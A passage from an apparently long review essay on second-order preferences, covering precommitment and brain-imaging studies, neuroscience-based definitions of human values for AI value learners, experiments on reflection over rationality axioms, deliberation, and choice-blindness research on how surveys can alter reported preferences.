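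Studer and colleagues compared two explanations. If people precommit to guard against weak will, they should do so most when the lesser reward threatens to win. The value of precommitting would be

ι·V(small) − V(large)

where ι, between 0 and 1, is the share of the small reward's appeal that remains after the person tries to suppress it. If people instead precommit to strengthen their motivation for something they already prefer, the value would be

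V(large) − V(small)

The researchers reduced the value of the large reward according to the effort it took, dividing it by 1 + εE, where E is the number of squeezes and ε is how much the person dislikes them. Suppose a man rates the better picture 8 and the lesser one 4, with ε = 0.2 and ι = 0.5:

| | V(large) | Value of precommitting, if it guards against weak will | Value of precommitting, if it strengthens motivation |
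|---|---|---|---|
| 2 squeezes | 5.7 | −3.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 squeezes | 3.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

On the willpower account, he should be keener to precommit when he has to squeeze six times than when he has to squeeze twice. The motivation account predicts the opposite, and the men's choices fit it in both tasks. They often removed an option they would almost certainly have turned down, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner who expects to choose the salad.

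We can learn little about addiction from this experiment. Waiting ten seconds for a photograph is a mild test of self-control, and precommitting carried no penalty. In the squeezing task, 11 of the men precommitted every time and 10 never did, which looks more like a settled habit than a fresh judgement on each trial. Still, if people precommit when they hardly expect to fail, a brain scan taken while they do so can't show that they are in conflict with their own desires.

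*Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) raises a more basic doubt, using a computer model to examine what a decision-maker needs in order to precommit, or restrict its own later choices. Suppose it discounts at a single constant rate, so that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. It values $100 now at 100 and $150 tomorrow at 150γ. Six days earlier, it multiplies both values by γ⁶, so the ranking is the same and it has no reason to restrict its later choice.

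Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model contains many simple learners, each with its own constant rate, and averages their valuations. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a dollar after a delay of t days is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

When the choice arrives, the $100 is worth 100 and the $150 is worth 150/2 = 75, so the model takes the $100. Six days earlier, the $100 is worth 100/7 (about 14) and the $150 is worth 150/8 (about 19). If the model can then take a path that leads only to the $150, it will. It therefore precommits even though none of the learners has any preference about its own preferences or those of the others.

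Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that such a system could learn to precommit from rewards alone, without consciously anticipating a change of preference. They say precommitment could also arise when a deliberate part of the mind foresees what a more impulsive part will do and acts to prevent it. They leave open how much human precommitment depends on this foresight. Experimenters have taught pigeons to precommit, so if pigeons are wantons, as Frankfurt thought, precommitment doesn't require a second-order volition.

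The argument does not depend on this particular model. *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014) reports that a rival model, which has no collection of learners, can also precommit after a small change, though the simulations were unpublished. Studer's results also fit one of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's predictions, that precommitment becomes more likely as the larger reward grows relative to the smaller one. The models don't show that people bind themselves in this way. Nadia may well hand over her £50 because she disapproves of her craving, but neither the act alone nor a scan of her brain during it proves that.

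### From a brain region to a state of mind

Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. It works only if the region is seldom active without that state. In symbols, if M is the mental state and A the activity,

P(M | A) = P(A | M)P(M) / [P(A | M)P(M) + P(A | not M)P(not M)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one decision in five involves a second-order preference, and that the frontopolar cortex is active in 80 percent of those decisions and 40 percent of the rest. Seeing activity there would then raise the probability that a decision involves a second-order preference from 20 percent to only 33 percent.

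The frontopolar cortex seems to be active in many kinds of task. Kapetaniou and Soutschek link it to metacognition, but also to remembering to do things and imagining the future. They favor metacognition as the explanation for the results of the stimulation studies. If stimulating the region had made future rewards more vivid, people should also have become more patient in ordinary choices, and they did not. This counts against one rival explanation, though failing to find an effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that none exists. It also doesn't show that people were evaluating their preferences rather than predicting them.

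The same review questions the usual view that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex controls impulses. Patience in choices about money is only weakly related to performance on tests of inhibition. It is more closely related to working memory, which keeps information in mind for immediate use. Kapetaniou and Soutschek therefore think the region represents the value of distant rewards instead of suppressing urges. If so, the men in Crockett's willpower task may have been keeping the better picture in mind rather than resisting the lesser one.

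Small samples are also a problem. Crockett's brain findings come from 20 men, whose impulsiveness correlated at 0.52 with how closely the frontopolar cortex was coordinated with the right dorsolateral region. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A similar correlation with a region further back in the brain was 0.90, which is suspiciously high. If random error accounts for 20% of the variation in one measure and 30% in another (reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7), we should expect a correlation no higher than √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, even if the two underlying traits match perfectly. The behavioural result is better supported, because Studer and colleagues also found that men waited for better pictures more often when they could precommit.

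A large replication of a related study gives some idea of which findings can be reproduced. In a 2009 paper since cited more than 2,000 times, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they decided what to eat, and concluded that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helps people take health into account. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 80 people, following a plan registered in advance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, again tracked how much people valued each food. This activity reflected both health and taste in people with good self-control, but only taste in the others.

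However, Scholz and colleagues found no strong support for the role of the dorsolateral region. Only 15 of the 80 participants counted as having good self-control, which weakened this comparison. The size of some effects also depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The brain's response to value therefore looks like a better basis for further work than the proposed mechanism of self-control.

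None of these studies identified the content of a second-order preference from brain activity. To do so, researchers would need people who crave cigarettes equally and smoke equally but differ in whether they approve of the craving. They would then have to find a pattern of activity that predicts approval in new people, and preferably for other desires too. They would still have to label the first scans by asking those participants whether they approved. If the answers reflected politeness or passing influence, a program trained on the scans would learn to detect that instead of approval.

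### Defining human values by looking at the brain

Some AI researchers have turned to neuroscience because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people value. In "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that people know little about their own values, and drew on research into how brains assign value to options. Many neuroscientists think several systems contribute to choice. One responds to cues by instinct, one repeats what has brought rewards before, and one works out the likely results of an action. In "The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)", an essay also from 2012, Muehlhauser wondered whether people would, on reflection, reject what the first two systems contribute. If so, an AI might extrapolate from the third alone.

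Neuroscience could at most separate the three systems. The reason for relying on only one of them is that people would endorse it over the others. That endorsement is a meta-preference, and nobody can read it off a diagram of the brain. It's also doubtful that people should always endorse the deliberate system. Berridge describes rats that had learned to avoid a lever because it signalled disgustingly salty water. When researchers made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives, they rushed to the lever before tasting the water again. A system relying on what the rats remembered would have kept them away from the salt they needed. Like Huck, they did better by following an impulse that went against what they had learned.

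In "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" (2016), Kaj Sotala suggested another definition, that values are mental representations to which the brain has attached positive or negative feeling, depending on context. For example, Nadia's idea of kindness might carry a warm feeling that makes her seek it out. This definition has the advantage of covering values that people have never had a chance to act on. But feelings also attach to things for poor reasons. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and would pay more for it, though their reported mood had not changed. An AI that took the feeling attached to the drink as evidence of what they value would be mistaking an effect of the faces for a value. Nadia's craving also carries strong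 positive feeling, so Sotala's definition needs a way to give weight to her disapproval of it.

In "Mammalian Value Systems" (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested treating human values as a combination of emotions shared with other mammals, human reasoning and thousands of years of culture. Second-order preferences presumably depend mostly on reasoning and culture, so the neuroscience of other mammals is less useful for understanding them. With Adam Safron, Sarma and Hay later proposed an organised effort to replicate the neuropsychology findings that matter most for human values before anyone designs AI systems around those findings. The mixed result of the dieting replication shows why that would be worthwhile.

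The same behaviour fits many combinations of values and ways of reasoning, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified and that better replication would not remove. Brain data can rule out some combinations, but someone must still decide which processes count as values and which as errors or habits. Armstrong's proposal starts with the comparisons people make inside their mental models, and it also requires assumptions about which comparisons to trust.

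Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, has since 2022 developed an account that does include approval. He thinks the brain assigns a positive or negative value to each thought a person has. Roughly, Nadia disowns her craving because the thought of a cigarette attracts her but the thought of herself as someone who wants cigarettes repels her. On this account, approval requires thoughts about oneself but no separate brain process. Researchers could begin to test the idea by scanning smokers as they consider each thought and checking whether activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the value of both. If it did, Watson could repeat his objection that a desire about a desire is just one more competing desire, and Nadia could not learn from the scan which one to side with.

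## What happens to preferences when people reflect on them

Researchers can also find out which side of a conflict a person takes by pointing the conflict out to her and recording what she does. Nadia might side with her wish to be rid of the craving, or she might decide, like the man who wanted a Porsche, that the wish was the real problem. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly with gambles rather than vices. Gambles work well because people accept simple rules for choosing between them and then break those rules when they choose.

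The theories that rely on a better-informed self assume that reflection leads to definite preferences, however a person goes about it. Reflection might make one person's answers consistent with each other and stable from month to month. It might also make different people's answers converge, which is a much stronger claim. Most of the experiments measure only whether one person's answers are consistent.

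### Hearing the arguments

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people answer inconsistently. A ticket drawn from 100 decides the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| C | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| D | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances are similar and D pays more. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same for A as for B, and the same for C as for D. Without those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. If u is the value of a prize to the chooser, picking A over B implies

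0.11 u(£1m) > 0.10 u(£5m) + 0.01 u(£0),

and picking D over C implies the reverse. The rule that shared outcomes should not affect a choice is called independence. The statistician Leonard Savage had built a theory on a version of it, yet he chose A and D himself when Allais asked him. On reflection he changed his mind and concluded that he had corrected an error.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices in a problem like Allais's, showed each person an argument for the choices they had not made, and asked again. Breaking the independence rule remained the most common pattern. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, describe a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which people read the arguments for both sides before choosing. These participants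 found the argument against the rule more compelling, but most still followed the rule in the Allais problem.

Imaginary choices by twenty-nine people are weak evidence, but the result has held up. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a recent experiment in which people also kept breaking independence after reading Savage's argument for it. The main contrary result from the early years is Kenneth MacCrimmon's. In 1968 he discussed several rules with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices fitted the rules either at the start or by the end. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives.

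These studies recorded first-order preferences before and after an argument, but not whether people *wanted* their preferences to obey the rule.

### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of a series of rules applied automatically to their choices or would rather choose for themselves. The rules were illustrated with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. Someone who selected transitivity, for instance, and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules in them. Finally, participants saw every case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change their choices,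 drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Selecting a rule expresses a meta-preference because it concerns how a person's preferences should fit together, not which things to prefer. Nadia could select transitivity and still rank smoking above everything else.

People selected the rules about 85 percent of the time. They might have done so to save effort or to please the researchers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A when you prefer A to B and B to C. People selected these only about 10 percent of the time. But people who had selected a rule did not break it less often. They broke it in 30 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be chance.

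There were 468 conflicts between a selected rule and a choice. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of them, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict standing in 37 percent. These averages hide large differences between the rules:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when it comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
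| Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a shared part when it is swapped for another | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with better chances of a high prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90 percent selecting it, but people were least willing to change their choices to follow it. Because it also accounted for two-fifths of the conflicts, a different mix of gambles would have given a different average.

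Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The 37 percent are harder to interpret, because Frankfurt's wanton would leave such a conflict unresolved, but so would someone who just wanted to finish the experiment. In a version that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last, which suggests fatigue.

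A follow-up with 500 people online, which covered only independence and its opposite, gives more reason for doubt. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and did so equally often for the opposite rule, which has nothing to recommend it. Participants who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36 against 17 percent), while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. Some people may have trusted a rule on a screen more than their own judgment.

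### Why the older and newer results differ

The results differ partly because the studies tested different rules. Slovic and Tversky tested independence, and in most conflicts with that rule Nielsen and Rehbeck's students also kept their gambles, either dropping the rule or leaving the conflict unresolved. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and asked, for each rule, whether people changed their choices to follow it more readily than to follow its opposite. They found good evidence of this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and keeping one's favourite when another option disappears. They then repeated the experiment for the second rule with 451 Americans, and the original findings held, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. But the reanalysis had little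 data for some rules. There were only seven conflicts with the opposite of "make the same choice again", so failing to find a difference there is only weak evidence that none exists.

Benjamin and colleagues offer another explanation. Slovic and Tversky gave people reasons to break the rule as well as reasons to keep it, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the rule by itself, and a simple rule with no argument against it is attractive. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design so that people could more easily see why they might break a rule. One of their choices was between these gambles:

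| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Dominance favours Gamble 1. Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, and Gamble 1 has a 62 percent chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58 percent for Gamble 2. But someone who takes Gamble 1 may end up with nothing and see that she could have had €30. Someone who hates regret enough could therefore knowingly take Gamble 2.

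Herweg and colleagues also left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and let all 237 participants revisit every relevant choice. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if they kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70 percent of the violations that fit one of these definitions were intentional.

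This contradicts Nielsen and Rehbeck less than it seems. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise a violation only if those people had selected the rule beforehand. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the rule and left out those who endorsed it but kept breaking it, a group that made up more than a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts. The role of regret is also uncertain. Some participants saw the prizes lined up as in the table above and others saw them in verbal lists, where regret should be less obvious, but the two groups behaved much alike.

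A system that imposed all the rules of rational choice on people's preferences would therefore overrule many of them. Imposing transitivity would be safer than imposing independence.

### Eight rounds of reconsideration

Most of these experiments let people reconsider once. Benjamin and colleagues instead had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then reconsider them in four stages. The students saw the same gamble described in several ways, such as a single draw or one draw followed by another. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

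Among the students who came back, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 percent at the start to 8.4 percent at the end. Circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of the possible cases. One kind of inconsistency didn't fall. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had given up a safe payment to reach the gamble, and they did so about as often at the end (14.2 percent) as at the start (13.9 percent). Economists usually say a forgone option shouldn't matter, but a minority of students apparently thought it should.

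Some of the improvement may have come from a wish to look consistent rather than from reflection. As a check, the researchers sometimes asked students to reconsider answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked. This doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, since a student with that wish would also leave matching answers alone. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording ("but in another question you chose...") hinted at an error. The fall in circular preferences is also partly a product of the format. The screen asked students either to number the options from best to worst, which rules out a circular ranking, or to refuse to rank them.

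The students' reasons for changing an answer matter more to anyone trying to discover what people "really" want. In 46 percent of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38 percent they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rules. But students who correct a mistake still have the preference they started with. If answering the questions changed a student's preference, a different set of questions might have changed it in another way.

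The second session helps to distinguish these possibilities. If reflection uncovers a settled preference, a student's final answers in the first session should match her final answers weeks later. The share of answers that matched across the two sessions rose from 68.1 percent before any reconsideration to 72.2 percent afterwards. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent. Students' answers therefore became slightly more stable between sessions, but this change was much smaller than the gain in consistency within a session.

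The students also shifted slightly towards riskier investments. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each student has an underlying attitude to risk and makes random errors around it. In the model, the average attitude stayed about the same, while the variance of the errors fell by roughly 70 percent. Most students were estimated to be quite tolerant of risk, so smaller errors would lead to riskier choices. This explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that each student already had an underlying attitude to risk. The researchers did not report whether students' choices became more alike.

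### Learning by trying

People also learn what they like from experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, asked what happens if experience is the only way to find out. They gave 646 people online a small budget to spend over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and imaginary fruits. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points that differed from person to person, and participants started with only a rough guess at it. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its value. Participants' points were converted to money at the end.

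Suppose bread is worth 65 points and a fruit is worth 78, but someone guesses that the fruit is worth only 55. She expects to lose 10 points by buying a unit of it instead of bread, so she may never try it. If she did, she would gain 13 points on every unit she bought from then on, or 39 points a round on a budget of three units. If she instead guesses 75 for a fruit that is worth 52, she will buy it once and find out. Because people discover their mistake only when a guess is high enough for them to try something, participants became too pessimistic on average about what they hadn't tried.

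Participants switched back and forth in the early rounds, then settled. They learned most of the values but not all. They were more likely to fail to learn a fruit's value if they first guessed it was low, if the fruit rarely appeared, or if it was offered beside something that looked better. People with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also missed more values. So two people with identical tastes could settle on different purchases because of what each happened to see early.

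The experiment shows that stable choices are poor evidence that a person has finished learning. A participant who had stopped trying new fruits could have felt as settled as Frankfurt required and still been wrong. The experiment concerned first-order preferences, but the same could happen with a second-order one. Nadia may be sure that she would hate being a non-smoker, and never go without smoking for long enough to learn otherwise. Because the researchers assigned the tastes, the experiment can't show that people have fixed preferences to discover.

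Experience does seem to change choices in problems like Allais's. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in which people broke the rule less often when they repeated the choices and saw how their gambles turned out. Repeating the choices without seeing the outcomes made no difference.

### Order, wording and company

None of the experiments on gambles tested whether the order in which people met the arguments affected where they ended up. The best evidence on order comes from studies of moral judgement. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers several versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may sacrifice one person to save five. In results published in 2015, the version they saw first affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected those of other academics.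 The effect was no smaller when the researchers made the philosophers wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. The study measured moral judgements rather than meta-preferences, but few people have more practice than philosophers at this kind of reflection.

Wording also matters, as Velleman argued against Brandt. More people will gamble with lives when the outcomes are described as deaths than when they are described as survivors. In two studies reviewed by Benjamin and colleagues, people saw both descriptions together, and the share who gambled fell between the shares for each description alone. That result could equally be the unbiased answer or a mixture of two biases.

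When people reflect in groups, their conclusions can depend on who else is in the group. In a study reported in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members of each group agreed more with one another after the discussion, even when they gave their views privately. But the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the cities moved further apart.

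Organizers of deliberative polls try to avoid this by drawing a random sample of the public, giving everyone balanced briefing papers and putting a moderator in each group. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that after deliberating, participants' rankings of policies came closer to fitting along a single line, such as from the least public spending to the most. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention. People can therefore come to agree on what the dispute is about while still preferring different policies.

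Language models can now lead the discussion. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, a model drafted a statement of a group's shared view, members criticised it, and the model revised it. Members' positions moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without the model. A different first draft might have led the same people to a different position, which would be worth testing.

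In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a model led each person through reflection separately. Twenty-one people considered whether a simulated character picking apples was behaving respectfully, and nine considered what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be harmed. Each person judged a few examples and gave reasons. The model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. Afterwards everyone judged the same 50 cases, and their judgments still differed widely.

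Blair and colleagues collected these judgements only after the dialogue, so we can't tell whether participants differed more or less beforehand. The disagreement among participants is therefore not clear evidence against convergence. The team wanted to build a system that could predict each person's judgements, and didn't need an earlier measurement for that. To study reflection itself, researchers would need one. They would also need to randomise which features the model suggested, because a person who adopts a suggestion may have recognised something she cared about all along, or may just have accepted it.

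### From an hour to a lifetime

The students in Benjamin's study spent about an hour on each session, which is long for an experiment but very short for reconsidering one's values. Their rate of inconsistency was still falling when the study ended. If each further eight rounds cut it by the same proportion, it would fall from 8.4 percent to about 3 percent and then to about 1 percent. If the remaining inconsistencies were deliberate, it would stay near 8 percent. The data fit either forecast. The students also lost some of their gains between sessions, so several short periods of reflection may not have the same effect as one long period.

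The rules in these experiments govern how a person's preferences relate to one another, and many different sets of preferences satisfy all of them. Nadia could rank running above smoking, her contented neighbour could rank them the reverse way, and both could obey every rule. So evidence that people come to accept transitivity is not evidence that they would come to agree about how to live, which is closer to what Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition requires.

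Short experiments are more informative when they find that reflection fails to remove an effect. The philosophers had thought about such cases for years, so their susceptibility to order is unlikely to come from inexperience or to disappear with another afternoon of reflection. It might still disappear with much more thought. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same facts and arguments in opposite orders, have them keep reflecting for months, and regularly measure the gap between the groups' preferences. A shrinking gap would suggest that the order eventually stops mattering. If the gap held steady or grew, there might be no single answer to what a person would want after reflection, because the answer would depend on how she reflected.

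## Checking that a reported meta-preference is the person's own

If the order of arguments can affect where a person's reflection ends, the design of a survey can affect what she reports wanting to want. Suppose Nadia rates smoking at +2 and says she would ideally rate it at −4. She may have wished for years to like cigarettes less, or she may have formed the wish when she read the question, or she may have given the answer she thought respectable. Which of these is true affects the measure's validity, meaning how well it measures what its designers say it measures.

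### What a good measure would do

Researchers can test a measure of meta-preferences in several ways:

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | Nadia gives about the same ideal rating a month later | Her two ratings differ as much as two strangers' ratings would |
| Agreement between methods | People who say they want to lose a craving also tend to accept help against it | Answers to one measure tell us nothing about answers to another |
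| Prediction | The answer helps predict attempts to quit, or later regret, better than a record of past smoking does | The answer adds nothing to the record |
| Framing | The order and wording of the questions make little difference | A new order or wording produces a different answer |
| Wish to look good | Answers stay the same in private and when they cost something | The wish to quit disappears once nobody is watching |

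No single test is enough to show that a reported meta-preference is the person's own. For example, someone who always gives the respectable answer will easily pass a retest, and a person may fail one because she has changed her mind.

Retests are especially hard on measures that subtract one rating from another, as DeMarree's discrepancy score does. If actual and ideal ratings vary equally from person to person, the reliability of the gap between them is

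(r − c) / (1 − c),

where r is the average reliability of the two ratings and c is the correlation between them. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the gap has a reliability of only 0.5. Half of its variation is then random error, compared with a fifth for each rating. It therefore makes sense to retest the ideal rating by itself as well as the gap.

The existing methods do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Measures of desired attitudes predicted some behaviour, but false feedback easily changed the results. People's goals to change their personality predicted small changes later. It is less clear whether a wish to look good affects these goals, because people asked for little moral improvement, which could mean that they weren't trying to impress anyone or that they didn't want to admit a moral fault.

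Some gym members accepted commitment contracts for opposite behaviours, so accepting a contract does not confirm that a reported meta-preference is the person's own. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, choosing a rule did not predict following it. Regret would be a useful further check, because an unwilling smoker should regret last night's cigarettes more than a contented one does, but these studies mostly looked at behaviour.

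### Four measures of one habit

Nadia could respond differently to each measure without contradicting herself. She says she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes and that ideally she would dislike them. On a questionnaire, she says she doesn't want to become more self-disciplined, because she thinks she is disciplined enough. She also turns down a contract that would cost her £50 if she smoked, because she wants to quit by her own effort.

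Her ideal rating and her statement about the craving are close in meaning because both concern what she would like to want. The contract concerns which desire she acts on, and the questionnaire concerns her character. We should therefore expect the four measures to be related but not interchangeable. None of the studies behind these measures compared all four in the same people, so we don't know how closely they agree.

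Research on first-order preferences gives some reason to expect weak agreement between people's self-reports and their choices. Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023), in *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, measured risk-taking, patience and altruism in 3,000 people across three studies. Participants rated themselves from 0 to 10 and also made choices about money, such as whether to take 100 units today or a larger sum in a year. The correlations between ratings and choices ranged from 0.14 to 0.49, so one measure accounted for 2 to 24 percent of the variation in the other.

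The order of the questions mattered too. In the study that used real money, the two measures of patience correlated at 0.49 when people made the choices first and 0.28 when they rated themselves first. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suspected that a general question about patience makes different people think of different situations, unless they have just been thinking about money. When they asked specifically about financial patience, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.41 and 0.38).

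Rating oneself first also changed behaviour. People who could give up to £10 to charity gave £3.93 on average if they had just rated their own willingness to share, and £3.18 if they had not. They may have been trying to live up to the rating. Similarly, asking Nadia whether she wants to be a non-smoker might make her more likely to accept a contract a minute later. The two measures would then agree partly because the first had influenced the second.

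A direct comparison would need several hundred people who smoke and spend hours a day on their phones. Everyone would complete all four measures for both habits, in random order and several days apart, then repeat them a month later. Researchers would also offer each person a contract that paid for *more* smoking or phone use, to identify people who would accept any contract. For the next six months, they would record what people did and ask at random moments whether they regretted it.

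Covering two habits allows a comparison that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. With invented correlations, the results might look like this:

| Pair of measures | If they capture meta-preferences | If they capture a style of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rating of smoking and contract about smoking | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ideal rating of smoking and ideal rating of phone use | 0.1 | 0.5 |

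In the last column, people who say on a questionnaire that they want to change one habit also say they want to change the other, but their answers are only weakly related to the contracts they accept. With about 200 participants, the study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

### Answers that the asking produces

Even when a person's answer is stable, the survey may have produced it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why the person preferred it. People noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned after the experiment. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers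 call this choice blindness.

Everyone later chose again from the same pairs. They repeated their original choice for 93 percent of the ordinary pairs but only 57 percent of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice 44 percent of the time and picked the face they had first rejected the other 56 percent.

The trick also works with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than faces do. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard. When the participants turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had reversed two of the statements they had rated. A person who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least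 one reversal, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

These changes can last for at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people rated political proposals on a tablet, which then moved some ratings to the other side of the scale. They accepted about half of the false ratings as their own. A week later, 41 percent of their answers on those proposals were on the opposite side from their original ratings, compared with 12 percent where the tablet had left the ratings alone.

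That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept false ratings on issues where they were less confident, and such opinions may shift anyway. Comparing all the altered ratings with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem. By that measure, the alteration moved people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and about 5 points after a week.

Strandberg and colleagues asked half of the participants to explain their ratings. Accepting false ratings shifted these participants' later answers more than it did for those who had only read the ratings aloud. An interviewer who misrecords Nadia's answer and then asks her to defend it could therefore change her view by accident. So could a language model that summarises her values wrongly and asks her to elaborate.

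*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) disputes that people fail to notice the swaps. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. They pointed out 56 percent of the swaps during the task. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified more than four-fifths of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they said nothing. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the task said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

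Thirty of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers explained anything, so many had noticed the swaps, though some may have worked them out afterwards by remembering their choices. Eight swaps are also easier to notice than two or three. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which suggests that some people who notice a swap stay quiet out of deference to the experimenter.

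If people don't object to an error in their recorded answer, a survey of meta-preferences ends up with the wrong answer whether or not they noticed. If they did notice, the researcher can help by making it easy to object. Noticing the error and keeping quiet doesn't readily explain why people's political answers were still different a week later, although some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had said. None of these experiments reversed a second-order preference. A researcher could do so by changing Nadia's ideal rating from −4 to +4 and asking her to explain it. People corrected strong and confident opinions more often than weak ones, so they would probably correct a reversed answer about a firm wish to quit more often than one about a mild wish to enjoy opera.

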